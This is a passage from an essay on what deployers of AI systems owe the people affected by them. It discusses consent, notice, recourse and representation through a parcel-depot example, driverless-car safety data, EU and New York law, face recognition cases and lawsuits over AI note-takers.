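Nobody asked pedestrians to consent to human drivers either. If a city required every pedestrian's consent for driverless cars alone, it would keep the more dangerous human drivers on its roads. In *IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept human drivers' record. On the ex ante view, an average pedestrian who meets a Waymo instead of a human driver has no complaint about safety.

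The comparison is per mile, so it matters whether Waymo miles are driven in place of human ones. At 18% of the human rate, 100 Waymo miles result in about as many injury crashes as 18 human-driven miles. The streets become safer only if more than about 18 of every 100 Waymo miles, including those without a passenger, replace human driving. That seems likely, but the crash rate can't prove it. Results also differ by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes of all kinds in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

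A good record in 2026 also does not justify Waymo's decision to open its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Nobody could have known the 82% figure then, and it could be calculated only because the people on those streets took the risk. In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) compare road testing to emergency research and argue that companies should share their test data, partly to compensate the public and partly so that the authorities who approve tests on the public's behalf know what they are approving.

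Their analogy supports more consultation than they ask for. An unconscious patient is in mortal danger, may gain directly from the treatment, and cannot answer. A pedestrian is in no such danger, and a city has months to consult its residents, even if it can't get an answer from each of them. The emergency rule's independent monitoring committee would also be worth copying. US companies must report crashes, but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that other companies do not, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates and pedestrians have no reason to assume that their cars match Waymo's record.

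Waymo's figures also imply roughly 185 injury crashes over those 270 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Someone hurt in one of them still needs a way to establish what happened and claim compensation. A city may also have other reasons to refuse the cars, such as their cameras or their effect on public transport. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder urged California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether the cars may operate in their communities. A vote would give residents representation, but if it allowed the cars, the people who voted against them would still encounter them.

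### When to ask

A deployer can get a long way with three questions, in this order.

1. Can the system leave one person out without changing anything for the others? If it can't, neither consent nor an opt-out is possible, and the deployer should not use either word. It has to justify the risk to the worst-placed group, get a decision from someone independent, publish the plans and the results, and set money aside for people who are harmed. If it can't justify the risk to that group, it should change the system or not run it.
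2. Would refusing cost the person anything that matters? If so, the deployer has to remove the cost before asking. If it can't or won't, it should treat the case as one where consent is impossible.
3. Can the deployer reach each person beforehand? If it can, it should ask, and take silence as a no. If it can't, and the risk is minimal, an opt-out may do, provided that people hear about it and can use it easily. Goldstein and colleagues list the proper use of opt-outs among the questions that research ethics has yet to settle, so a deployer should be slow to rely on one for anything serious.

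The depot's routing program fails the first question. The scoring software passes the first, because it could skip a worker who objected, but it fails the second as long as managers use the scores to decide whom to warn. If the depot offered workers an optional wrist sensor that alerted them to bad lifting, and kept the readings from their managers, it could genuinely ask each of them for consent. The depot can't leave a stranger out of the van footage, but it could blur the front of any house on request before storing the footage, and tell every household on the routes how to ask.

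## Deciding between notice, recourse and representation

The depot's managers have to decide what to offer everyone who can't give meaningful consent. Notice, recourse and representation protect different interests, and a deployer that chooses between them on cost alone may give people a right they can't use.

### Notice and the ability to plan

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for such a right based on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes planning ahead to meet the rules, getting mistakes corrected afterwards, and having some input into what the rules are. These parts also match notice, recourse and representation fairly well.

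Suppose the depot's software counts any ten-minute gap between scans as idle time. A picker who spends ten minutes looking for a replacement scanner will get a warning unless they know about this rule and tell a supervisor first. Vredenburgh compares such cases with punishment, which most people think is legitimate only if the person had a chance to obey the rule. People need to know what they would have to do to get a different result if they are to plan, so a notice that the depot "uses AI to support performance" would not help the picker.

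Notice also lets people avoid a system or complain about it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop about US government AI, calls notice a prerequisite of contestability. It recommends notifying individuals when an automated process has decided their case, and notifying the public before an agency adopts such a system. Public notice matters more to people who object to the system being used at all.

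One objection is that people who know the rules will game them. If the software counts scans, workers may scan the light parcels first and leave the heavy ones for someone else. That is mostly a fault in the measure, and Vredenburgh suggests explaining which behaviour produces the result the organisation wants, such as parcels leaving on time. The other objection is cost. Vredenburgh replies that people need only a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, so nobody has to publish code or write a personal explanation for each worker.

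Notice is cheap partly because residents who read about 80 vans a day will still hear 80 vans a day.

### Recourse and other people's mercy

The simplest argument for recourse is that every system makes mistakes. If 5% of the depot's 1,000 warnings a year are wrong, 50 go to workers who did nothing to deserve them. Vredenburgh adds that planning around a set of rules makes sense only if you can expect to get mistakes corrected.

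Proof that something happened is often not enough to challenge it. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not know that a test score might be grounds for a complaint. They need to know why the deployer thinks the rule used to assess them is appropriate and applies to them.

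Those reasons can be fairly general. An Australian government system looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. People with seasonal work earned nothing in some fortnights and a lot in others, so the system sent many of them mistaken debt notices. Anyone who knew the method could see the mistake without reading the code or knowing what any official was thinking.

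In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations that right requires, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. This is a serious problem for complex models. The Lawfare recommendations accept that some techniques may be incompatible with contestability, and conclude that governments should not use them for decisions about individuals. A private deployer could reasonably follow the same rule for decisions as serious as a dismissal.

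The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a deeper argument for recourse, which applies even when nobody has made a mistake. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power over you. Prospect's *Just freedom* explains this through Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora's husband lets her do as she likes, but he could stop at any time, so Pettit says she is not free. A picker whose kind manager cancels every unfair warning is in a similar position. The picker is better off than one with a harsh manager, but could lose that protection if the manager leaves or has a bad week.

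A right to an independent review would influence how the manager treats the picker, even if the picker never used it. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) compares citizens who can challenge their government to newspaper editors. Editors can reject an article, but they also influence articles they never touch, because writers anticipate their objections. Similarly, a manager who knows an outsider may read the file has a reason to check the scanner log before issuing a warning.

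Pettit was writing about governments, and many employers would not meet his conditions. The two sides need some shared idea of what counts as a good reason, those in power must make clear what they are doing and why, and people must have grounds to trust whoever hears the challenge. An appeal to the manager who issued the warning does not meet the last condition.

Even a good appeals process doesn't change who holds the power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes this point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board can make Meta's moderation more legitimate, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Likewise, a depot panel could hear every appeal fairly without ever asking who chose ten minutes.

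### Representation and unaccountable rule

The most familiar argument for representation appeals to political equality. *Democratic AI governance* (Unver, 2025) draws on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, among others, to define democracy as collective decision-making in which each person has a fair and equal opportunity to influence the result. Christiano argues, roughly, that people disagree about what is good for them and that everyone is biased towards their own point of view. Someone who claims the right to settle a shared matter alone therefore treats the others as inferiors, even if they mean well.

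This argument works best where people have roughly equal stakes in the same set of decisions, which is not the case around the depot. It could support giving workers a say over the scoring and residents a say over the routes, but not giving everyone an equal vote on every decision. Vredenburgh also thinks that people generally have no claim to equal influence over private organisations, only a claim that those organisations take their interests into account, which a parcel company could accept while still making its decisions alone.

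Elizabeth Anderson's argument about the workplace is harder for a private company to escape. *Private Government* (2017) argues that most US workplaces are dictatorships, because bosses govern in ways that are "largely unaccountable to those who are governed" (quoted in Maden 2026). In a preface to EPI's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, Anderson adds that this power extends to employees' lives off duty. Workers and employers may look like equals when they sign or end a contract, but in between, employers give orders and workers follow them.

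The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same book that employers have to compete for workers, which limits how badly they can treat them. That is true where workers can easily find another job, but much less so if the next warehouse is 40 kilometres away or uses the same software. Anderson's description also fits US law better than the law of countries where employers need good grounds for dismissal and have to deal with elected employee bodies. Those protections weaken the conclusion but don't eliminate it, since a work pace that a program sets for 400 people is still a rule they had no part in making.

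Residents don't work for the depot, so Anderson's argument doesn't apply to them. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) uses a wider idea of domination from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, in which some people can set the conditions in which others act, and the others have no such power in return. The routing program affects when a child can safely cross the road, and the child's parents have no influence over the program.

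Representation also lets people propose policies, which a complaints process doesn't. Pettit distinguishes between adopting a bad policy and missing a good one. People who can only object are well placed to stop the first kind of mistake, but correcting the second requires someone who can make proposals. Residents with only a complaints line can say that the vans are too loud, but with a share in the decision they could propose a later start on school days, which the managers may never have considered.

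This doesn't mean the depot should poll everyone. Pettit shows that people who each hold consistent views can still vote as a group for inconsistent decisions. For example, this could happen if three residents voted on whether vans should leave Mill Lane, whether leaving it would justify later deliveries, and whether deliveries should be later.

- Ana votes yes, no, no.
- Ben votes no, yes, no.
- Cleo votes yes to all three.

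Each person's views are consistent, but majorities want the vans to leave Mill Lane, agree that this would justify later deliveries, and reject later deliveries. The managers couldn't follow that instruction, and it has no reasoning behind it that anyone could contest. A small panel that meets can notice the contradiction and reconsider, which is why Pettit prefers representatives to frequent referendums.

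### Fair treatment and right answers

Deployers often justify recourse and representation by saying that people accept decisions more readily when the procedure is fair. There is a lot of evidence for this, much of it from the psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues. In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), Tyler studied how people judge whether the police and courts have treated them fairly. Seven things independently affected their judgments, including whether the authorities were honest and unbiased, whether people could put their case, whether the decisions were good, and whether there was a way to correct errors. What people meant by fairness depended on the situation rather than on the kind of person they were.

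According to Wielinga and Buijsman's summary of the research, people are more satisfied with an outcome when they think the process was fair, whether or not the outcome favours them. Tyler grouped the main elements of a fair process as voice, neutrality, trust and respect.

That finding is about acceptance. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, defines procedural justice as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures, and people can rate a procedure highly even when it gives wrong answers. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* found that public support for courts depended most on whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned about people, and less on whether they gave people a voice and decided neutrally.

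Suppose two depot offices each hear 100 appeals, 20 of them against warnings that were wrong. One office listens kindly but cancels only two of those 20 warnings, while the other is brusque but cancels them all. On Tyler's evidence, workers might well leave the first office happier, and a manager who measured success by a satisfaction survey would copy it. In his 2005 review of the field, Robert MacCoun reasonably calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword.

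An experiment by Lee and colleagues in 2019 has the same ambiguity. Groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. The algorithm seemed fairer to them when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how it worked didn't have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman think being heard made the difference, but they allow that people may instead have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's answer was already the best one. If so, the procedure gave people good evidence about the outcome, which is much more reassuring than if it only made them feel better.

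A fair hearing can improve decisions. A picker may know that the scanner in aisle 9 keeps losing its connection, which no score would show. But a deployer has to check separately whether hearings do improve decisions, by having someone independent re-examine a sample. Wielinga and Buijsman also argue that people deserve a hearing even if it changes nothing, because refusing one treats them as if their views don't count. That is a moral claim, which Tyler's surveys neither prove nor refute.

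### The case against participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against giving more people a say in AI. He argues that broad public participation rests on weak grounds, overlaps with existing institutions, uses a lot of resources in ways that create injustice, and has moral blind spots of its own. He also argues that it is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

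Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, set out the first objection in detail. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a shared cooperative system could each justify it. Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these. For example, a court that uses software to help with sentencing was already coercing people before it bought the software.

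Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is coercive in a broad sense because nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. That sense is too broad, since nobody can opt out of electricity either. Wielinga and Buijsman give a better counterexample, social media feeds and search engines, whose pervasive effects would not exist without their algorithms. But the depot workers' case doesn't depend on this argument. If their employer already had power over them, they already had a reason to want a say in how it used that power, including through the scoring software.

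Himmelreich would rather make the bodies that already administer decisions more democratic. This is good advice where such a body exists and has the necessary powers. *Power to the People?* (2022) favours participation but also accepts that some decisions are better left to democratic institutions and laws. If the city council can already restrict vans on residential streets, the depot doesn't need to create a residents' assembly to decide the same thing. A residents' panel would not be redundant, though, if the council can't see the routes or change them.

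The panel need not cost much, at least for a small system. If the depot paid 12 residents €20 an hour for four two-hour meetings a year, it would spend €1,920, which is very little for a company with 60 vans. Payment also partly answers Himmelreich's worry that the people with most at stake often lack the time and money to take part. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes scaling the effort to the risk, and comparing its cost with the cost of a harmful deployment. Delay is a harder objection to answer when waiting is dangerous. A deployer could make an urgent safety fix at once and let the panel review it later, provided it can reverse the fix.

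*The urban right to AI* proposes giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and leaving the technical work to experts within those limits. Some critics say that ordinary people don't understand the technology, but residents could set these limits without having to choose a routing algorithm.

The objection with the least satisfactory answer is that the loudest people may take over. If the depot opens a meeting to everyone, the people who come may be confident homeowners from one street who want the vans on another. The depot could choose panel members by lottery and reserve seats for the streets that would receive the traffic. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that a lottery may produce a group that looks more like the population, but that people may accept elected representatives more readily. Neither method stops a majority from being selfish, so people on the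 losing street still need a way to challenge the panel. Pettit makes the same point about elected governments.

A deployer can also hold meetings just so that it can later say people were involved. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that participants often cannot refuse the system altogether. Before joining a panel, a resident could ask the managers to name one decision that the panel could change against the managers' wishes. Empty consultation is surely one real drawback of democratising AI. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that there may be real drawbacks, though they reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions.

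### If the results are good

Some philosophers hold that accuracy and fair results are all that make an automated decision legitimate, and Taylor's focus on outcomes suggests a similar view. If this is right, notice, recourse and representation may not matter when the system works well. The usual reply, which New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* also gives, is that someone still has to decide what counts as a good result.

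The reply is stronger when people agree on the goal. Nearly everyone wants fewer pedestrians to die, so a driverless car's safety record can settle much of the argument about its safety. But people disagree about how fast a warehouse should work. The software can measure parcels per hour very accurately, but that doesn't settle how much back pain is acceptable in exchange for moving more parcels.

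Compensation has a similar limit. It suits a broken wing mirror because both sides can look up the price. Suppose the depot paid each resident on the busiest streets €50 a year for the traffic. Some residents would be glad of the money, but the depot would have set the amount alone, and the payment would not make the street quieter for those who wanted that. If residents could negotiate the amount, or refuse it and ask for fewer vans, they would have representation as well as compensation.

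### A rule of choice

Most of what a deployer owes depends on four features of a case. The first is whether people can leave, which affects how much power the deployer has over them. The second is whether the harm is individual or diffuse, since this determines whether anyone has a decision to appeal. The third is whether the harm can be reversed, which determines when help has to arrive. The fourth is whether people are complaining about an error or about the system's purpose, because an appeal can settle only a complaint about an error.

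Notice comes first in every case, because people can't use recourse or representation without it. Notice alone is enough only if people can easily avoid the system and it doesn't single anyone out.

A deployer should add recourse wherever the system singles a person out or causes someone an identifiable loss. If the deployer can reverse the harm, the review can come after the decision takes effect. Otherwise, someone with the power to stop the decision has to review it beforehand, and the deployer still needs money to compensate people for mistakes the reviewer misses.

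People should also have representation when they can't easily leave and either object to the AI system's purpose or suffer harm too diffuse for individual appeals. Representation is most urgent when the harm is irreversible, because a later vote can't undo it.

The choice depends partly on whether people can avoid the system. If a shop posts a sign about its face recognition and an equally good shop across the road doesn't use it, notice may be enough, with recourse for anyone the system misidentifies. If every shop in town adopts face recognition, customers can no longer avoid it by shopping elsewhere, and they gain a claim to representation. They would do better to take that claim to lawmakers than to each shopkeeper.

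For the depot, the rule gives these results:

| Group | Harm | Reversible? | Can they leave? | Usual complaint | What the depot owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 workers | Individual warnings; a pace that applies to everyone | Warnings yes; job losses only partly | Only by losing the wage | Error and purpose | Notice, recourse and representation |
| Passers-by whom the vans film | Diffuse until someone identifies them | Footage yes; its use no | Rarely | Purpose; error if misidentified | Notice, recourse for anyone identified, and representation through the local council |
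| 2,000 residents on the busiest streets | Diffuse noise, fumes and danger | Routes yes; injuries no | Only by moving house | Purpose | Notice and representation; recourse for a crash or damage |

The entry for passers-by is the weakest, because the local council is a poor representative for visitors who may never return to the street. But the council is independent of the depot, and it could press the managers on whether the vans need to film at all and how long the depot may keep the footage.

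### Why recourse fails the residents

Suppose a resident of Mill Lane complains about a van that passed at 7:10 on Tuesday. A reviewer checks the record and finds that the van was on a public road, below the speed limit, and on the fastest route to its first delivery. The reviewer rightly rejects the complaint. The same would happen to complaints about the other 79 passes that day.

The program never made a decision about the resident, so there is no score to correct or warning to withdraw. Even a sympathetic reviewer couldn't move the van for this resident alone.

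The resident objects to the combined effect of the vans, which can't be seen in any single trip. If taking Mill Lane instead of the main road saves each van 20 seconds, a reviewer who looks at one trip will weigh that against the noise of one van and probably see nothing wrong. Over 80 trips a day, the depot saves about 27 minutes of driving, and everyone on Mill Lane lives with 80 vans. It is reasonable to ask whether that exchange is fair, but the question never comes up in an individual appeal.

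The depot should still record the complaints. Individual challenges can expose a fault in a whole system, as the Lawfare recommendations note, and managers who received 200 letters from one street would know where to look. But the letters can change the routes only if they reach someone with the authority to decide that 27 minutes is not worth it.

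## Giving notice that people can act on

The depot owes notice to every group on its managers' list, including those it also owes recourse or representation. Even if the managers published a privacy policy with every fact the law requires, it would be no use to someone on the pavement as a van goes past.

### What, when, where, to whom and what next

The managers can decide what to include by asking what a reader could do with each line of a draft. The depot's name, for example, lets someone complain to the right company. They can cut "We take your privacy seriously" because it gives readers nothing to act on. A few facts, such as the legal basis for filming, matter mainly to someone already preparing a complaint. These belong in a longer document, and the short notice should include directions for finding it.

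Notice has to reach people while they can still act differently. A pedestrian may need it by the previous street corner, and a job applicant needs more time. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI agents, mentions that New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires employers to notify candidates ten business days in advance. That is enough time to send a question and get an answer.

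The same reasoning applies to where signs go. European data protection regulators advise in their guidelines on video cameras that people should be able to tell an area is under surveillance before they walk into it, which means a sign directly beneath the camera is too late.

Notice goes to everyone on the managers' list. Many of them are not customers, and some don't read the local language. A blind resident can't read lettering on a van. Any deployer that relies on signs therefore needs a second channel, such as a letter or a phone line.

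Finally, the notice needs to include what readers can ask for, who has the authority to do it, and the date by which they will get a reply. If the managers can't think of anything readers could ask for, better wording won't help because the problem is in the system.

### The legal duties and whom they miss

Four provisions of EU law do most of the work.

| Provision | Who must get notice | When | Who misses out |
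|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 13 | People whose data the controller collects directly from them | When it collects the data | People who are affected but appear in no data |
| GDPR Article 14 | People whose data it gets from somewhere else | Within a month, or sooner if it contacts them or passes the data on | As above, plus people whom it would take disproportionate effort to reach |
| AI Act Article 26(11) | People about whom certain high-risk systems make decisions, or help to make them | No set time | People affected by any other system, or by one that makes no decisions about individuals |
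| AI Act Article 50(3) | People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | At first exposure at the latest | People exposed to any other kind of AI |

The GDPR requires notices to include the most information. Among other things, the controller must say who it is, why and on what legal basis it is using the data, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data, and what rights people have, including the right to complain to a regulator. For solely automated decisions, it must also describe the logic and the likely consequences, though this requirement doesn't settle what someone can learn about a particular decision.

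In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm collected data directly from the people they filmed, so Article 13 of the GDPR applied. The court accepted that a sign could give the most important information first, with the rest somewhere easy to reach. The same reasoning should cover a camera on a van.

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 26(11) will require deployers only to tell people that they are subject to such a system. A recital suggests also telling them the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes.

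Article 50(3), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires clear and accessible notice for only two kinds of system, and it exempts lawful uses for detecting crime. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the examples of software that sorts people into age groups from an image of the face and software that infers a gamer's emotions from a recording. A shop camera that guesses a customer's age therefore requires an Article 50(3) notice, while one that only matches the customer to a list of suspected thieves does not, though the shop would still have its GDPR duties.

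None of the four rows covers residents of the depot's busiest streets or people near a data centre. People near a data centre mostly depend on public notices of permits. By contrast, employment rules give workers and their representatives further rights to notice.

### What happened in New York

The best evidence on whether deployers comply comes from New York City, which has enforced its Local Law 144 since July 2023. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) summarises it, the law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a recent bias audit, information about that audit is public, and candidates have been notified. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each race and gender. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8.

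In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found posted audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The students found no audit for over 95% of employers, but nobody outside the companies could know how many of those employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether they are covered. An employer that posts nothing may be in breach, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the tool heavily enough for the law to apply. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, and a ratio below that is commonly treated as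 a sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The city's enforcers had trouble telling these cases apart. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, in a December 2025 audit, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches at 32 companies where the city had found one. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city struggled most when employers had disclosed nothing, and that applicants often don't know AI has screened them. Applicants who don't know about the tool have no reason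 to complain, so the city, which waits for complaints, doesn't learn of the problem.

Lawmakers could fix part of this by making every employer above a certain size publish a statement saying whether it uses such a tool. A missing statement would then be a breach that anyone could spot. But even with full compliance, applicants could do little, because employers must explain how to request an alternative selection process but the city's rules don't require them to provide one.

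### Registers and street signs

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020. Designers have also developed street signs for sensors, with icons showing what the sensor collects and a code to scan for more information. There is very little evidence on whether residents read the registers or the signs. Governments tend to publish how many systems a register lists, which measures officials' work, but seldom how many people have opened it.

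Even the number of listed systems may be wrong. A 2026 audit faulted New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

Research on other notices suggests that many people don't read them. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network, 74% skipped the privacy policy and 98% missed clauses in the terms, including one giving up their first-born child as payment. A pedestrian on the way to work probably reads less than those students, who were sitting at a screen and about to sign up for something.

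A register can help residents who never open it if a journalist, councillor or campaign group reads it for them. It can work with only a few readers, as long as they can find a system and the name of whoever is responsible for it. A street sign can't rely on intermediaries in this way, because the people walking past need to read it themselves.

### Face recognition in streets and shops

In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled on a case brought by Edward Bridges, a Cardiff man who said South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was out shopping before Christmas and again at a protest. The force had announced its cameras on social media, put up posters and handed out leaflets. Bridges said that on the first occasion he saw no sign until he was too close to the police van to avoid it.

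The court found three faults, none of which better signs would have fixed. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, and the force had never done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges lost on proportionality because the court accepted that the effect on him was small compared with the benefit. The Metropolitan Police's later policy survived Thompson and Carlo's challenge, so clearer rules can satisfy a court even when passers-by are no more able to refuse.

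Someone who reads the sign may not be free to act on it. In 2019, near a police trial in Romford, east London, a man covered his face with his clothing as he passed the cameras. Officers stopped him, photographed him anyway and, after he swore at them, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 without telling customers, and had discouraged staff from mentioning it. According to the commission, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers around, searched them and accused them of theft in front of their families. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, and agreed not to use the technology for five years.

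The FTC's order against Rite Aid contains perhaps the best model of notice in this area. If Rite Aid later used a biometric surveillance system, it would have to tell people when it added them to a database and again when it acted against them because of a match, and then answer their complaints in writing. Unlike a sign at the door, which is the same for everyone, these notices would go to the few people with something to challenge, when they needed it. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so nobody will learn how well the notices work there.

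British shoppers could use notice that they can act on. A London woman told reporters in December 2026 that Sainsbury's had banned her for life after its face recognition wrongly flagged her as a shoplifter, according to Crow's Nest's *Sainsbury's banned a 58-year-old customer…* (2026), a news digest. The supplier, Facewatch, runs a system that alerts shops when someone on its watchlist comes in. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the company was preparing to alert the police as well, within about four seconds. A false match could then lead to a visit from the police instead of an argument with a guard, even though the sign by the door could stay the same.

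Police use is growing too. SC Media reports that the Metropolitan Police plans fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The force is also piloting face recognition on 100 officers' phones, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). Police can't post a warning sign ahead of a camera that moves with an officer. In August, eight campaign groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned roll-out, according to *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live* (Collings, 2026).

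The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) mostly proposes limits on the police. Officers would use the cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, and shops would get a separate legal code. These are plans from November 2026, so for now anyone a shop misidentifies has to rely on general data protection law.

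The same Crow's Nest digest describes a Kentucky case in which a US federal judge refused immunity to a detective who had arrested an innocent man solely on a face match. The ruling lets the man continue suing the detective, which gives people a remedy after the event.

### People who happen to be in the room

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are on a call, and Ana turns on an AI note-taker without mentioning it. Under a one-party consent rule, Ana's consent is enough to make the recording lawful. Under an all-party rule, Ben and Cleo must also consent, which they can't do if they don't know they're being recorded. US federal law follows the one-party rule, but 11 states require everyone's consent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent*.

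*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that, under the federal rule, one person's consent doesn't count if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. People suing the note-taking company Granola argue that it breaks California's all-party consent law and that this also defeats its federal defence.

Many of these lawsuits depend on whose recording it is. If the software is only Ana's tool, like a tape recorder, the company behind it has arguably intercepted nothing. If the company also uses the conversation to train its own models, it looks more like a stranger listening in. In August 2026 a federal judge in California let the main wiretapping and privacy claims against the note-taking company Otter.ai proceed but dismissed the computer-hacking claims (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims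 against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) attributes the ruling to the allegation that Otter kept conversations for its own commercial purposes.

Other rulings have gone both ways. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed a suit over an AI system for phone orders to proceed. In January 2026, an Illinois judge dismissed a claim, brought under federal law alone, about AI transcription of calls to dental clinics (Holland & Knight, 2026). In July, a judge dismissed a suit over Google's use of Gemini in email and meetings, partly because the plaintiffs could switch the features off. That reasoning wouldn't fit someone who writes to a Gmail user and has no setting to change. The plaintiffs have since filed an amended complaint. None of these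 early rulings decides whether a company broke the law.

The complaints also show how a notice can be true but useless. Bleicher and Landis report that a caller to a Chipotle restaurant was told the call "will be recorded", but allegedly not that an AI company, SoundHound, would keep the conversation to improve its models. Granola offers ways to alert other people in a meeting, but its customers have to turn them on. A participant without an account also can't opt out of having the conversation used for training.

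Doctors have good reasons to want AI note-takers. In a study of 263 clinicians that Becker's cites, burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with one, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused all of the change. Patients have a strong claim to be asked, because asking is easy. AI note-takers are one of the few kinds of ambient AI for which real consent is possible, since the patient is in the room, the doctor can leave the software off for that visit, and refusing need not affect the treatment.

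Patients say that clinics haven't always asked before recording them. One patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego says in a lawsuit that he learned of a recording only by reading his medical notes (KPBS, 2025). He also alleges that the software falsely wrote in charts that patients had consented. If he is right, an audit of those charts would have shown that the patients consented. TechTarget describes a similar suit from April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, and *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one in Pennsylvania. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that a parent is suing Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over claims that the vendor used children's conversations to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the claims.

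Few states specifically require clinics to disclose AI tools that record visits, JUCM notes, so patients mostly depend on general recording laws. It may also be hard to check the software's work afterwards. A Washington judge has held that patients have no right to the audio, comparing it to handwritten notes, according to AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

Giving notice is harder with smart glasses, because the wearer may walk past hundreds of people. Meta's glasses show a small light while recording. A stranger has to notice the light, know what it means and object, all while the camera is running, and people have found ways to disable the light. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta says it may ban or sue those who offer services to disable it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a lawsuit over Meta's privacy promises now includes bystanders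 as well as buyers. In Europe, the GDPR may not apply to a wearer who films for purely personal purposes, so the wearer may not have to notify the people filmed.

### How notice fails

An unread notice is the easiest failure to detect. The managers could stop 20 people just after they pass a sign and ask what it was about. If only two know, the sign isn't working, however complete it is. An unused contact line also suggests that the notice is failing, though it might just mean that nobody minds.

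If most callers ask about something that has already happened to them, as the Sharp patient did, notice is coming too late for them to choose. The remedy is to give notice earlier rather than add detail to it.

When a notice offers no alternative, people read it and carry on as before. They might also do so because they are content, so the deployer has to ask some of them what they would have done if they objected. If they would have had to stay at home or find another job, the notice has informed them without giving them a choice, and the deployer owes them something more.

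The worst failure is to give notice instead of limiting what the system does. Rite Aid could have put a large, clear sign on every door and still accused innocent customers. A deployer is probably making this mistake when it answers objections to the practice by pointing to the sign, or when the system gains new powers and only the wording of the notice changes. It helps to ask what the deployer has decided not to do with the system.

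### A notice for the depot's vans

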